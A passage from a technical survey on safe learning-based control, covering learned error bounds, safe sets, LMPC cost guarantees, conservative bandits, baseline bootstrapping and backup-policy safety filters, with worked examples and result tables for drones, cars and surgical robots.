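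Cherenson and Panagou had to solve two problems to apply the rule to a drone. The first is that a drone measures its position and speed but not the force that the model failed to predict. They therefore add up the unexplained change in the state over a recent period. They also assume that the unexplained part of the dynamics changes no faster than a limit $L_d$, so a large peak in it must noticeably affect the sum. If the sum is at most $q$ and $q$ is small, the peak is at most $\sqrt{2L_d q}$. The second problem is that the error over a planning horizon is known only after the horizon has passed. With a horizon of ten steps, they therefore keep ten separate bounds and update one at each step.

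The guarantee is that, in the limit, at least 90% of the planning horizons are safe on average. This would permit a crash in every tenth horizon, so it is much weaker than the theorem of Koller and colleagues, which limits the chance of even a single violation. Cherenson and Panagou also assume, rather than prove, that the controller can always find a safe action for the current bound.

In simulation, a quadcopter had five seconds to fly nine metres through a narrow gap between two obstacles in changing wind:

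| Method | Error bound held | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal bound, model adapts | 98.77% | flew through the gap |
| Conformal bound, model fixed | 94.0% | did not enter the gap |
| Disturbance observer | 50% | hit an obstacle |

In the second case, the fixed model made larger errors and the bound grew with them, which left the gap too narrow for the planner. A safe controller should respond to a poor model this way. However, the flights are too short to test a long-run average, because at 20 decisions per second each of the ten bounds receives only about ten updates. The simulated force also included random noise, which can jump from one moment to the next and so doesn't strictly satisfy the limit $L_d$.

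### Invariant sets from recorded transitions

*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) constructs the safe set directly from recorded transitions for systems whose motion is itself random. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is a system in which each state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. In a linear MDP, these probabilities are weighted sums of known features of the state and action, with unknown weights. A set is a *probabilistic controlled invariant set* if, from every state in it, some policy keeps the system inside for $N$ steps with probability at least $1-\epsilon$.

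The search starts with all permitted states and shrinks the set:

1. Working backwards from the last step, the computer estimates for each state and action the chance of staying in the current set.
2. It subtracts a margin for estimation error, again of the form $\beta\sigma$, and keeps the value for the best action.
3. It removes every state whose chance is below $1-\epsilon$.
4. It repeats the procedure with the smaller set until no more states drop out.

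The result is only a candidate, because the search tends to keep states for which the data happen to overestimate the chance of staying in the set. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore test the candidate on data not used in the search. If the set passes, it is a probabilistic controlled invariant set with a confidence that the user can choose. This confidence accounts for randomness in the data, while $\epsilon$ accounts for randomness in the system's later motion. Even when $\epsilon$ is small, the risk can accumulate over many steps. If the chance of leaving the set is 0.1% per step, the chance of staying inside for 4,000 steps is about 2%.

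A *safety filter* can use such a set to supervise any learning algorithm, replacing a proposed action if it isn't on the list of safe ones. The test system was a simulated car in a valley that has to swing back and forth to climb out. Hashimoto and colleagues removed the usual walls, so that the car could leave the permitted region. They tried two standard learning algorithms, DQN and SARSA, in 30 runs each:

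| Algorithm | Fully safe runs, no filter | Fully safe runs, filter | Reached the goal, no filter | Reached the goal, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 9 | 30 | 23 | 28 |
| SARSA | 9 | 30 | 23 | 20 |

The theorem doesn't account for these results. The car isn't a linear MDP, because its motion is deterministic. As its starting state shifts, the probability of landing in a given region jumps between 0 and 1, and a weighted sum of smooth features can't reproduce such a jump. The width of the error margin was also a tuning parameter in the experiment, as in the pendulum tests of 2018. The evidence for safety is therefore only the measured results, and 30 safe runs out of 30 are still compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 10%. SARSA reached the goal less often with the filter, probably because the filter blocks some of the fast swings that the car needs to get out of the valley.

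## Whether cost still cannot rise when the dynamics are learned

A controller with a learned model can satisfy every constraint and still perform worse from one run to the next. When the model is exact, the planned cost at the start of a run lies between the costs of two successive runs:

$$J^{j-1}_{0\to\infty}(x_S) \ \ge\ P^j(x_S) \ \ge\ J^{j}_{0\to\infty}(x_S).$$

Either inequality can fail when the model is wrong.

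### How a wrong model raises the cost

The inequality on the left requires the model to reproduce the previous run. Take the integer-position example again, but allow any real position. In the model, a move covers at most 3 units. Each step that starts anywhere other than 0 costs 1, and plans are two steps long. Suppose every real move is 10% longer than the model predicts, and a recorded run went from 6.6 to 3.3 to 0 at a cost of 2. In the model, two moves cover at most 6 units, so no plan gets from 6.6 to 0. The best plan ends at the stored position 3.3 and has a planned cost of 3, which is higher than the previous run's cost of 2.

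The inequality on the right requires the system to reach the predicted position. Suppose every real move is 10% shorter than predicted. At position 6, the plan 6, 3, 0 has a cost of 2. The first move ends at 3.3 instead of 3, and from there the controller needs two more moves, so the expected total cost rises from 2 to 3.

Updating the model between runs can also break the guarantee that cost cannot rise, because the new model may not reproduce a run that the old one did.

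### A bound that allows for model error

If the model is only slightly wrong, the cost should rise only slightly. The following bound makes this precise. It is an illustration, not a published theorem, and it assumes that

- the planning problem has a solution at every step,
- the system always arrives within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the predicted state,
- the planned cost changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between two states,
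- the fallback plan still works in the model, so that the planned cost would fall by at least the current charge if the prediction were right,
- the run lasts $T$ steps.

Let $\hat x_{t+1}$ be the predicted next state and $x_{t+1}$ the real one. Then

$$P^j(x_{t+1}) \ \le\ P^j(\hat x_{t+1}) + L\varepsilon \ \le\ P^j(x_t) - h(x_t,u_t) + L\varepsilon.$$

Adding up these inequalities over the whole run, and using the fact that the planned cost is never negative, gives

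$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} h(x_t,u_t) \ \le\ P^j(x_S) + T L\varepsilon.$$

With $T = 100$, $L = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the allowance $TL\varepsilon$ is 2, so a run with a planned cost of 50 costs at most 52. The value of $\varepsilon$ can come from the error bounds for learned models. If such a bound holds at all steps simultaneously with 95% probability, the cost bound holds with at least that probability, provided the other assumptions hold.

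The allowance doesn't accumulate from run to run if the controller stores all earlier runs. If the model can reproduce the opening of the best earlier run, that opening is then a candidate for the first plan, and each new run costs at most 2 more than the best one so far. If the model can't reproduce it, the planned cost may be higher, but the operator can see this before the run starts.

A larger problem is that $T$ may be unbounded. Near the goal, the cost per step can drop below $L\varepsilon = 0.02$, and the planned cost then no longer has to fall. The system may hover around the goal without reaching it, while the allowance grows by 0.02 with every step.

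### Why the constant L may not exist

The original LMPC method requires each plan to end exactly on a stored state, so a tiny error can make the best end point unreachable. For example, suppose each step in the integer example now costs the distance to the goal, and plans are one step long. The first run visited 9, 8, 7, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the stored cost-to-go is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 at position 3 and 10 at position 4.

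| Current position | End point from the list | Planned cost | End point in the convex hull | Planned cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 12 | 3 | 12 |
| 6.01 | 4 | 16.01 | 3.01 | 12.05 |

With the list, an error of 0.01 raises the planned cost by 4.01, and an error of 0.0001 still raises it by about 4, so no finite $L$ can bound the increase per unit of error. With the convex hull, the plan can end at 3.01, and the planned cost rises by only 5 per unit of error.

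The planned cost can even become infinite, because a plan may be unable to end on a stored state. In the regulator with a position and a velocity, the next position is the current position plus the velocity, whatever the action. If an error makes this sum differ from every stored position, no one-step plan ends on a stored state.

The hull therefore helps with cost as well as computing time, but the proof that it is invariant requires linear dynamics. If an error carries the system too far outside the hull, the controller cannot find a feasible plan, so the bound above has to assume feasibility separately.

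### Three results from 2025

A proved bound of a similar form comes from Hashimoto, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Iterative Learning Model Predictive Control with Neural Certificates*. They replace the stored states with a learned function $V$, which supplies both the terminal set and the terminal cost. Each step counts for less than the one before by a factor $\gamma$ below 1. Their theorem states that

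$$J^{j} \ \le\ J^{j-1} + \frac{\gamma^N(\delta_1+\delta_2)}{1-\gamma}.$$

The number $\delta_2$ limits how far $V$ exceeds the recorded cost at each step of the previous run, which affects the left inequality in the cost chain. The number $\delta_1$ limits how far the decrease in $V$ falls short of the required amount when the controller uses the fallback action, which affects the right inequality. The theorem still requires exact dynamics, so it covers errors in the terminal cost but not in the model.

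The bound depends heavily on $\gamma$. With the paper's simulation settings of $\gamma = 0.8$ and $N = 15$, a combined error of 0.1 allows cost to rise by 0.018. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it would allow a rise of 8.6. These rises could also add up over many runs, because the controller learns a new $V$ after each run and the theorem bounds only the rise from one run to the next.

Hashimoto and colleagues also tested a case that their theorem doesn't cover. The controlled system was a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, in a physics simulator, while the controller kept its simple model of the motion. The original LMPC method ran on the same task for comparison:

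| Iteration | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned terminal function | 5.51 | 3.93 | 3.35 | 3.08 | 2.97 |
| Original LMPC | 5.51 | 4.20 | 3.69 | 3.32 | 3.01 |

Both costs fell at every iteration. They were close to the costs in a test with an exact model, so the model error was probably small.

Petrenz and colleagues allow for unknown constants in a linear system. After each step, their controller discards all values of the constants that could not have produced the observed motion under any permitted disturbance, so the true values always remain. They prove that the long-run average cost per step is at most $L_h \bar s$, where $\bar s$ is the size at which the region of possible states settles and $L_h$ limits how fast the stage cost changes as the state and action vary. $L_h$ exists because the stage cost is quadratic and the states and actions are bounded. For example,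 $x^2$ changes by at most 8 per unit change in $x$ when $x$ stays between −4 and 4.

If we divide the illustrative bound by $T$ and let $T$ grow, it takes the same form, with an average cost of at most $L\varepsilon$. An operator cannot tell from either average whether the next run will cost more than the last. Petrenz and colleagues' limit is also the same for all iterations, because $\bar s$ depends on the initial range of the constants and not on what the controller has since learned.

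The method was tested on a simulated mass with a spring and a damper, whose stiffness and damping were not given to the controller. After 20 iterations, the cost was 139 with a horizon of 18 steps, 140 with 12, 149 with 8 and 161 with 6. A controller given the constants would have reached 135. A comparison controller, which learned the constants but not the terminal set, reached 159 with a horizon of 25. Learning the terminal set improved the result at all but the shortest horizon. These costs are from the last iteration only, so they don't show whether the cost ever rose from one iteration to the next.

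*Iterative Learning Predictive Control for Constrained Uncertain Systems* (Zuliani, Balta and colleagues, 2025) deals with the change of model between runs. The controller follows a given reference, and part of the dynamics is an unknown function of state and time. If the controller simply predicted this part from the values measured on the last run, the predicted cost could rise. It therefore chooses, separately for each time step, between the latest measurement and the value it used before. The number of these yes-or-no choices doesn't grow with the number of runs. Because the old model stays available, the *nominal* cost, which the model predicts for a run without noise, never rises, although the cost of the real run still can.

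### An unknown limit on acceleration

The first LMPC paper included a test with partly unknown dynamics. Rosolia and Borrelli gave the simplified car an acceleration of $s\,a/\sqrt{1+a^2}$, where $a$ is the controller's command, so the acceleration stays below $s$ however large the command is. The true value of $s$ was 1, but the controller had to learn this while driving around the obstacle.

The extended state included an estimate $\hat s$ of $s$ and its error $e = s - \hat s$, and an added action changed the estimate. After each step, the controller compared the car's actual motion with the predicted motion to compute $e$, which it could do only if the car had been speeding up or braking. Each step cost $1 + 10e^2$, so correcting the estimate lowered the cost.

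| Iteration | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 65 | 33.635 | 24.216 | 19.625 | 19.625 | 17.625 | 17.625 | 16.625 | 16.625 |

The final run took 16 steps, the same as when the controller knew the limit. The remaining 0.625 is the penalty for an error of 0.25 on the first step, after which the error was zero.

The cost never rose in this test, but Rosolia and Borrelli don't prove that it couldn't have. Their formal statement is that if a locally optimal solution of the extended problem has zero error after the start, its path is also locally optimal for the original problem. This doesn't show that the estimate will become correct. While the estimate is wrong, the car doesn't arrive where the plan predicted, so the proof about cost doesn't apply. The test was also easy, since there was no noise and the model was exact except for one missing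 number, which a single measurement was enough to determine.

### Keeping the running total near a baseline

Some guarantees on performance need no dynamics model. They concern rewards, the opposite of costs, and compare a learner with an existing policy, the *baseline*. *Conservative Bandits* (2016) considers a learner that picks one option in each round, such as a version of a company's website, and receives a reward. At every time $t$, its total reward must be at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of what the default option would have earned:

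$$R_t \ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\,B_t,$$

where $R_t$ is the learner's total up to time $t$ and $B_t$ is the default's. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the company never loses more than 10% of its revenue to experiments.

The difference between the two sides is a *budget* for experiments. Suppose the default earns 10 a day. Each day on the default adds 1 to the budget, and a day on an untested version can use up 9, because it may earn nothing. The learner must therefore run the default for nine days before the first such experiment. If the experiment earns nothing, the total after ten days is 90, exactly the permitted minimum.

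This calculation requires the baseline policy's expected reward and a lower bound on rewards. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) first assumes that the learner knows the baseline's expected reward, which is often reasonable when a company has used the policy for years. It then extends the method to the case where the learner must estimate that reward from all the data, including the rounds in which it followed the baseline.

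The budget works less well for machines than in bandit problems, where each round starts afresh, because a machine's state carries over. A car that has just run wide in a corner is still in a bad position when the baseline takes over. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that choosing the baseline policy may therefore not add to the budget immediately.

*Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a stricter constraint, under which the expected reward must reach $1-\alpha$ of the baseline's in every round. Extra reward from earlier rounds can't make up for a later shortfall, so in the website example the learner may only try versions already expected to earn at least 9. It can estimate the reward of untested options because expected reward is a linear function of an option's known features, so results for one option help predict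 the rewards of similar ones.

In both versions, the baseline stays fixed as the learner improves. A learner that now earns 20 a day may therefore drop back to 9 without violating either constraint, whereas LMPC with an exact model would have to keep earning at least 20.

### Testing a new policy before adopting it

*Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) applies *high-confidence policy improvement* to a self-driving car. The algorithm uses test data to compute a lower confidence bound on a candidate policy's expected performance, and adopts the candidate only if this bound exceeds the current policy's estimated performance. Suppose the current policy scores 100 and the candidate scores 110 with a margin of 14. The lower bound is 96, so the algorithm rejects the candidate. With four times as much data, the margin would shrink to about 7 and the bound would rise to about 103,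 so the algorithm would adopt the candidate.

The data may come from the old policy. A common method weights each recorded run by how much more likely the candidate policy is than the old one to take the same actions. If the candidate is three times as likely to take the recorded action at each of ten steps, that run gets a weight of 59,049. A few runs can then dominate the estimate, so long tasks need a lot of data.

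According to the 2024 paper, performance should improve monotonically, but its rule does not guarantee this, for two reasons. The rule accounts for uncertainty in the candidate policy's performance but not in the current policy's, which may be better than estimated. Each test also carries a risk of a wrong decision. If that risk is 5%, the chance of at least one mistake in 20 independent tests can be as high as 64%.

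### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

A learner may have only a fixed set of recorded data and be unable to run new trials. For this case, Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, train a policy that should perform at least as well as the baseline policy that produced the data. The new policy can depart from the baseline where data are plentiful and copies it elsewhere.

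Suppose that in some state the baseline chose action A 70 times, B 20 times and C 10 times, and that the method requires 15 observations of an action before changing how often it is chosen. C has too few, so the new policy must keep choosing it 10% of the time, whatever its estimated reward. The new policy can divide the other 90% between A and B in any proportion, so if B has the higher estimated reward, B gets all of it. An overestimate of C's reward therefore can't make the new policy choose C more often.

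On randomly generated decision problems, the method was safer than existing algorithms and performed better on average. The guarantee holds only with high probability, and it requires enough observations of every action whose probability the new policy changes.

*Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaces the strict threshold with a limit on change that tightens as uncertainty grows. The share of C could then move a little away from 10%. The method keeps a guarantee, and the paper reports better results than earlier methods. The baseline may also be unknown, for instance when the recordings show the decisions of doctors or farmers. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) estimates it from the same data and still proves a guarantee relative to the true baseline.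 In the paper's experiments, performance was only slightly worse than with a known baseline.

### Every run, the total or the average

The guarantees differ in what they bound and in what they compare it with:

| Method | What it bounds | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| LMPC with an exact model | cost of every run | previous run |
| *Conservative Bandits* | total reward at every time | $1-\alpha$ of the baseline's total |
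| *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* | expected reward in every round | $1-\alpha$ of the baseline's reward |
| High-confidence policy improvement | expected performance of each new policy | current policy |
| Baseline bootstrapping | expected performance of the new policy | policy that produced the data |

Suppose the baseline's reward is 10 per run. Rewards of 10, 14 and 11 in successive runs would break the guarantee of LMPC, because the third run is worse than the second, but they satisfy the constraint on the running total. A policy with a reward of 12 in nine runs out of ten and zero in the tenth has an expected reward of 10.8. Both policy-improvement methods could accept it, even if the tenth run ends in a crash, so an engineer using them on a machine has to enforce safety constraints separately.

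LMPC also produces too little suitable data for these methods. In a given state, the controller always takes the action its optimiser returns, so its recordings contain little evidence about any other action. An operator could collect that evidence by driving several trial laps with the updated controller before adopting it, but no guarantee would cover the cost of those laps.

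## Safe sets represented by learned models

LMPC accepts a plan only if it ends on a stored state or in a hull of stored states. Both tests work when a state is a handful of numbers. A robot that steers by camera receives images, and even a small colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 numbers. Even if the robot returns to exactly the same position, sensor noise or a slight change in the light will alter some of these numbers, so in practice no new image matches a stored one.

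When states are images, the controller has to estimate from examples whether a state belongs to the safe set, because blending stored images can produce an image that matches no real state. For example, averaging an image with a robot arm on the left and one with the arm on the right gives an image with two faint arms. Unlike the error bounds from Gaussian processes, the estimates in this section come without a stated probability of being right.

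### SAVED: close to an earlier success

In *Safety Augmented Value Estimation from Demonstrations (SAVED)*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) worked with robots that had fewer than 17 state dimensions but unknown dynamics. They fit a density model to the states from successful runs and counted a state as safe if its density was above zero, which for their chosen model means that the state lies within a distance $\alpha$ of a stored state.

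The first data come from slow but safe demonstrations. Five neural networks learn the dynamics, and five more learn the cost-to-go. After each run, the networks train on the new data, but only successful runs add states to the safe set. The software may also drop old states, because an improved controller may no longer be able to complete the task from them.

Like ABC-LMPC, the controller plans with the cross-entropy method. It simulates each action sequence several times with the learned model and discards the sequence if any simulation ends outside the safe set or if too many break a constraint.

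The distance threshold $\alpha$ of this safe set has to be tuned. In the wall example, a car 30 metres from the wall at 15 m/s can just stop. A car 28 metres away at 16 m/s needs 34 metres to stop, but its state is only 2.2 units from the first car's, so it would also count as safe with $\alpha = 3$. In a simulated task with an obstacle, a small $\alpha$ kept the controller from exploring, while a large $\alpha$ led it into unsafe regions early in training.

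SAVED never violated a constraint in four simulated navigation tasks, three of which had obstacles. Without the safe set, it succeeded much less often, especially around obstacles. In the task without obstacles, it started from demonstrations that took about 118 steps on average and needed fewer than 30 after ten iterations.

Thananjeyan and colleagues also trained it on a da Vinci surgical robot, whose cable-driven arms are hard to control precisely. To tie a knot, one arm had to wrap a thread around the other while staying within a 1 cm tube around the demonstrated path. More than 75% of the first 50 training runs succeeded, compared with fewer than 5% for the other learning methods. Training took about an hour. The trained controller then tied the knot in all 20 trials, taking 21.9 steps on average, compared with 34 in the demonstrations.

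The arm occasionally left the tube during training. The settings allowed this because the planner could accept a sequence even if up to 20% of its simulations broke a constraint. In another task, the arm had to trace a figure of eight but took a shortcut where the path crosses itself. The states around the crossing were all safe, but the shortcut skipped half of the task. The researchers had to divide the figure into two segments and train on each separately.

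### LS3: a classifier for compressed images

Measuring the distance to every stored state becomes slow as the data grow, and distances between raw images are a poor measure of how similar the states are. *LS3* (Wilcox, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) therefore compresses each image to 32 numbers with an *autoencoder*, a neural network that learns to reconstruct images from a short code. The other models use these codes to predict the next code, the future reward, whether the goal has been reached, whether a constraint is broken, and whether the state belongs to the safe set.

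The safe-set model is a *classifier*, a network that outputs a probability. It trains on states from successful runs as positive examples and on all other states as negative ones. The initial data must therefore contain demonstrations and failures, including deliberate constraint violations.

A run may fail late, after passing through many safe states, and these would all become negative examples. To soften this, the classifier learns the target

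$$\max\{\mathbb{1}(s_t),\ \gamma\, p(s_{t+1})\},$$

where $\mathbb{1}(s_t)$ is 1 if the state $s_t$ comes from a successful run and 0 otherwise, $p$ is the classifier's own output, and $\gamma$ is a factor below 1. Suppose a failed run passed through a state whose successor has an output of 0.8. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the target for that state is 0.72 instead of 0.

The safe set consists of all codes whose output reaches a threshold, which the controller adjusts as it runs. Planning works much as in SAVED, but on codes. A planned sequence must end in the safe set with high probability, and each state along it must have a low probability of breaking a constraint.

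In the simulations, a point had to get around an obstacle, a two-jointed arm had to reach a target without entering a forbidden zone, and a robot had to push three blocks forward without knocking them off a table. The results table gives the share of training runs that reached the goal, followed by the share that violated a constraint. The last column shows results for a standard learning algorithm that starts from the same demonstrations but has no safe set.

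| Task | LS3 | LS3 without safe set | Soft actor-critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 98.8% / 0.5% | 81.8% / 1.9% | 0.0% / 0.6% |
| Reaching | 87.0% / 10.2% | 73.6% / 24.7% | 50.2% / 14.6% |
| Pushing | 64.8% / 10.7% | 36.6% / 12.2% | 42.5% / 3.3% |

The safe set raised the success rate in every task. It more than halved the violations in the reaching task, but the difference in the pushing task was small enough to be due to chance. Wilcox and colleagues explain that soft actor-critic had fewer violations in the pushing task because it rarely made enough progress to get near the edge of the table. A low violation rate is therefore weak evidence of safety if the success rate is also low.

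Wilcox and colleagues also tested LS3 on the da Vinci robot, which had to guide a cable past an obstacle using only camera images. LS3 became faster than the demonstrations and violated constraints less often than two comparison methods, neither of which learned the task. But in two of the three simulations, its violation rate was around 10%, which would be unacceptable for most machines. They acknowledge that the theoretical guarantees do not hold for continuous approximations of the safe set.

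### How few demonstrations are enough

In the original LMPC method, a single successful run is enough to start from. Learned safe sets need many more. Quessy, Richardson and East (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision*, ran a controller like LS3 on three simulated navigation tasks with images of 64 by 64 pixels and varied the number of demonstrations:

| Task | Demonstrations needed | With "optimistic forgetting" |
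|---|---|---|
| Around a block, controlling velocity | 125 | 25 |
| Through a narrow pipe, controlling velocity | 50 | not stated |
| Around a block, controlling acceleration | no number was enough | 125 |

With too few demonstrations, the agent failed completely. Its first runs missed the goal, and their states became negative examples for the classifier. This shrank the safe set and made it harder to plan a route to the goal, so the next runs failed too. In one test that started with 50 demonstrations, the safe set had almost vanished after 50 updates, and the agent stayed where it started. This can't happen with a sampled safe set, because a failed run removes nothing from it.

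The remedy, which Quessy and colleagues call *optimistic forgetting*, is to delete the last 25 runs from the data if their return was too low. This keeps the safe set open towards the goal. However, if the deleted runs include collisions, the agent also loses evidence about where the danger is.

### Why a cautious estimate can still fail

A designer might try to avoid errors by making the estimate cautious, so that it contains only states that really are safe. But a subset of the largest control-invariant set need not be control-invariant itself. Suppose a network has learned the highest safe speed for each distance from the wall and is too cautious at one point:

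| Distance to the wall | Highest safe speed | Learned limit |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 15 m/s | 15 m/s |
| 15 m | 10 m/s | 8 m/s |
| 5 m | 5 m/s | 5 m/s |
| 0 m | 0 m/s | 0 m/s |

The learned set is not invariant, even though every state in it is safe. From 30 metres at 15 m/s, the car's only safe action is to brake fully, which brings it to 15 metres at 10 m/s, a state missing from the set.

An MPC controller that uses this set as its terminal set can reach a state where it has no feasible plan. Suppose the horizon is two steps and the car is at 70 metres and 20 m/s. The controller may hold the speed for one step and then brake, since that plan ends at 30 metres and 15 m/s, inside the set. One step later, the car is at 50 metres and 20 m/s. Even with full braking, the new plan ends at 15 metres and 10 m/s, outside the set. The planning problem therefore has no solution, although the car could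 still stop in time.

### Sets that the system may leave for a few steps

In this example, the car would be back inside the learned set one step later, at 5 metres and 5 m/s. Lunardi and colleagues use this observation in their 2026 paper, where they call a set *K-step control-invariant* if, from every state in it, the system can be in the set again after exactly $K$ steps without violating a constraint on the way. An ordinary control-invariant set is the case $K = 1$. The four states at the learned limit, without the one at 15 metres, form a 2-step control-invariant set.

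Standard MPC can't exploit such a set, because it applies the safe-set constraint only to the end of the plan. The paper analyses three controllers that can:

- *Receding constraint.* If the last plan reached the set at step $r$, the new plan must reach it at step $r-1$, which is the same moment in real time. The controller also tries to end the plan in the set, but only under a penalty. When it succeeds, the strict constraint moves back towards the end.
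- *Parallel constraints.* The controller solves $N$ planning problems, each of which requires a different step of the plan to lie in the set. It uses the solution that reaches the set latest.
- *Hard terminal constraint.* The plan must end in the set, as usual. If no such plan exists, the controller continues with the old plan and tries again at each step.

At 50 metres and 20 m/s, the receding constraint only requires the car to be in the set after one step, and the state at 30 metres and 15 m/s meets this requirement. From there, a two-step plan again ends in the set, at 5 metres and 5 m/s. The car has a plan at every step until it stops at the wall.

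The receding constraint guarantees recursive feasibility if the set is K-step control-invariant for some $K$ up to the horizon and the penalty is large enough. An earlier version of the proof allowed the number of steps to differ from state to state. The 2026 paper corrects this, because each new plan may enter the set at a different state, and returning to the set from that state could take too many steps every time.

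Parallel constraints guarantee recursive feasibility under a weaker condition. For some $r < N$, every state that can reach the set in $r$ steps must also be able to reach it in more than $r$ and at most $N$ steps. The hard terminal constraint guarantees safety under a similar condition, but the system may have to follow an old plan for up to $N$ steps without reacting to new measurements.

These conditions are as hard to verify exactly as ordinary control invariance, so Lunardi and colleagues measured how often two learned sets for a robot arm failed them. They tested 100,000 states near the edge of each set and counted those for which a solver found no suitable motion:

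| Condition | Four joints | Five joints |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary control invariance | 0.91% | 0.72% |
| Return after the same number of steps from every state | 0.69% | 0.56% |
| Condition for the hard terminal constraint | 0.031% | 0.079% |
| Condition for parallel constraints | 0.02% | 0.071% |

The condition for the receding constraint fails only slightly less often than ordinary invariance. The other two conditions fail at most one-ninth as often, but none of the three holds everywhere, so the theorems don't apply to either set.

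### Stopping when no plan is left

The controllers therefore have a last resort, the *safe abort*. When the robot is close to its planned entry into the safe set and the controller has not found a plan that enters later, the controller computes a motion that brings the robot to rest from the planned entry state. If the next planning attempts also fail, the robot follows the old plan to that state and then carries out the stopping motion.

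A cautious estimate is enough for this, because the learned set only has to be a subset of the states from which the robot can come to rest within a given number of steps. The stopping motion may leave the learned set. In the wall example, the car at 30 metres and 15 m/s could brake to a stop by passing through the state at 15 metres that is missing from the set. The computer must also finish the calculation in time. In the simulations, the calculation took 1.71 milliseconds on average and stayed below the time step of 5 milliseconds in 99.76% of cases.

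Lunardi and colleagues reduce the learned speed limit by a safety margin to make the estimate cautious. They compared the controllers in 400 simulated tasks in which an arm with four joints had to reach a target next to a ball without hitting it or the ground. Standard MPC without a terminal set failed almost 70% of the tasks with a horizon of 15 steps. With a horizon of 45 steps and a margin above 30%, the receding-constraint controller failed less than 2% of them. A controller that required every plan to end at rest never failed, but its cost was more than 30% above the optimum, versus roughly 15% to 18% for the controllers with learned sets.

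With horizons of up to 30 steps, all three controllers also failed less often than MPC with the same learned set as a soft terminal constraint. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the constraint's position, because the soft version also lacked a safe abort and a check that rejected faulty plans. In a further test, the simulated arm had the wrong masses, and failures became more frequent as the errors grew. The receding and parallel constraints still did better than standard MPC.

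Lunardi and colleagues tested the receding constraint on a real arm with six joints. The arm followed a box in a person's hand and violated no constraints, even when the person deliberately led it towards obstacles. Because joint friction would have disturbed the feedback, each plan started from the state predicted by the previous plan instead of the measured state, and the arm's built-in controller tracked the planned motion. The test therefore shows that the planner can produce safe motions for a real robot, but not that it can recover when the robot strays from its plan. Planning also took longer than the available 10 milliseconds in 8% of the cycles.

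The paper acknowledges a gap between its theorems and its software. The solver performs only one round of improvement per time step, so its plans may violate constraints. The program then checks joint limits and obstacles, and keeps the old plan if a check fails. It doesn't check whether the plan enters the learned set, because requiring this caused many unnecessary aborts. In one simulation, the state that should have been in the set was at times slightly outside it.

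### Checking a backup policy instead of learning a set

Learning the set also takes much longer as robots get more complex. Generating the training data took about 10 hours for four joints and 72 hours for five. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) checks states by simulation instead of learning a set. A state counts as safe if a backup policy simulated from it reaches a small *base set* within a fixed time without breaking any constraint. The base set surrounds an equilibrium, and a simple controller provably keeps the system inside it.

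The states that pass this test form a control-invariant set. From any of them, the backup policy brings the system closer in time to the base set, where it can then stay, so every later state also passes. The learned speed limit, by contrast, left out a state along the way.

The backup policy is a neural network, but nothing has to be proved about it, because the simulation checks its behaviour from each state. A bad policy makes the set smaller but not unsafe. In the wall example, suppose the base set is a standstill. If the backup policy brakes fully, the car at 15 metres and 10 m/s passes the test. If it brakes by only 2.5 m/s per step, the simulated car hits the wall and the same state fails, even though it is safe under full braking.

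Yun and colleagues train the backup policy by reinforcement learning. A simulated run that reaches the base set safely after $n$ steps receives a reward of $b^n$, with $b$ below 1, and any other run receives zero. The policy therefore learns to return quickly and from as many states as possible. A second network then learns the actual task. At each decision, a safety filter replaces the network's proposed action with the nearest one after which the backup policy can still reach the base set safely. The filter is also active during training, so the second network learns to work within the filter's limits.

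The first test was a simulated vehicle with three state variables that had to stay in its lane. Replacing a hand-designed backup policy with the learned one raised the measured size of the safe set from 0.23 to 0.33. In a separate test that gave the backup policy more time, the safe set covered 98.18% of the largest control-invariant set, as computed numerically on a grid. This figure is for a single slice of the set, at 5 m/s. It doesn't show how much the method would cover in a system with ten state variables, where such grids are impractical.

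The second test did have ten. A simulated quadrotor had to fly a vertical loop whose top was half a metre above a ceiling it was not allowed to cross. It never crossed the ceiling in 10,000 test flights, and its average position error was 0.59 metres, compared with 1.34 metres for the hand-designed backup policy. When Yun and colleagues removed the filter after training, every flight became unsafe, because the task network had learned to fly with the filter and not to avoid the ceiling by itself.

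The simulation and the filter must run at every decision. On a graphics processor, a decision took 0.34 milliseconds for the vehicle and 0.62 for the quadrotor, or 0.82 when the quadrotor also had to stay between two walls. A longer backup route enlarges the safe set but adds conditions for the filter to check.

Yun and colleagues' guarantee requires known dynamics without disturbances, and they haven't tested the method on hardware. The method therefore can't replace LS3 for a robot that has only camera images and a learned model, since a simulation with a wrong model might reach the base set when the real robot would not. The simulation also checks the backup route only against constraints the designer has written down.

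## Failure regions that nobody has mapped

A backup route can pass every check in simulation and still lead through a hazard that the simulation doesn't contain. The *failure set* consists of all states that the system must never enter. An *unmapped failure region* is a part of this set that is missing from the controller's constraints. A controller can end up in the failure set for different reasons:

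- The constraint is on the list, but the dynamics are uncertain. The controller has the position of the wall but not the car's exact braking distance. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) studies this problem and requires every policy tried during learning to be safe, not only the final one.
- The constraint is missing from the list. The controller may have the exact braking distance, but nobody has told it about the wall.
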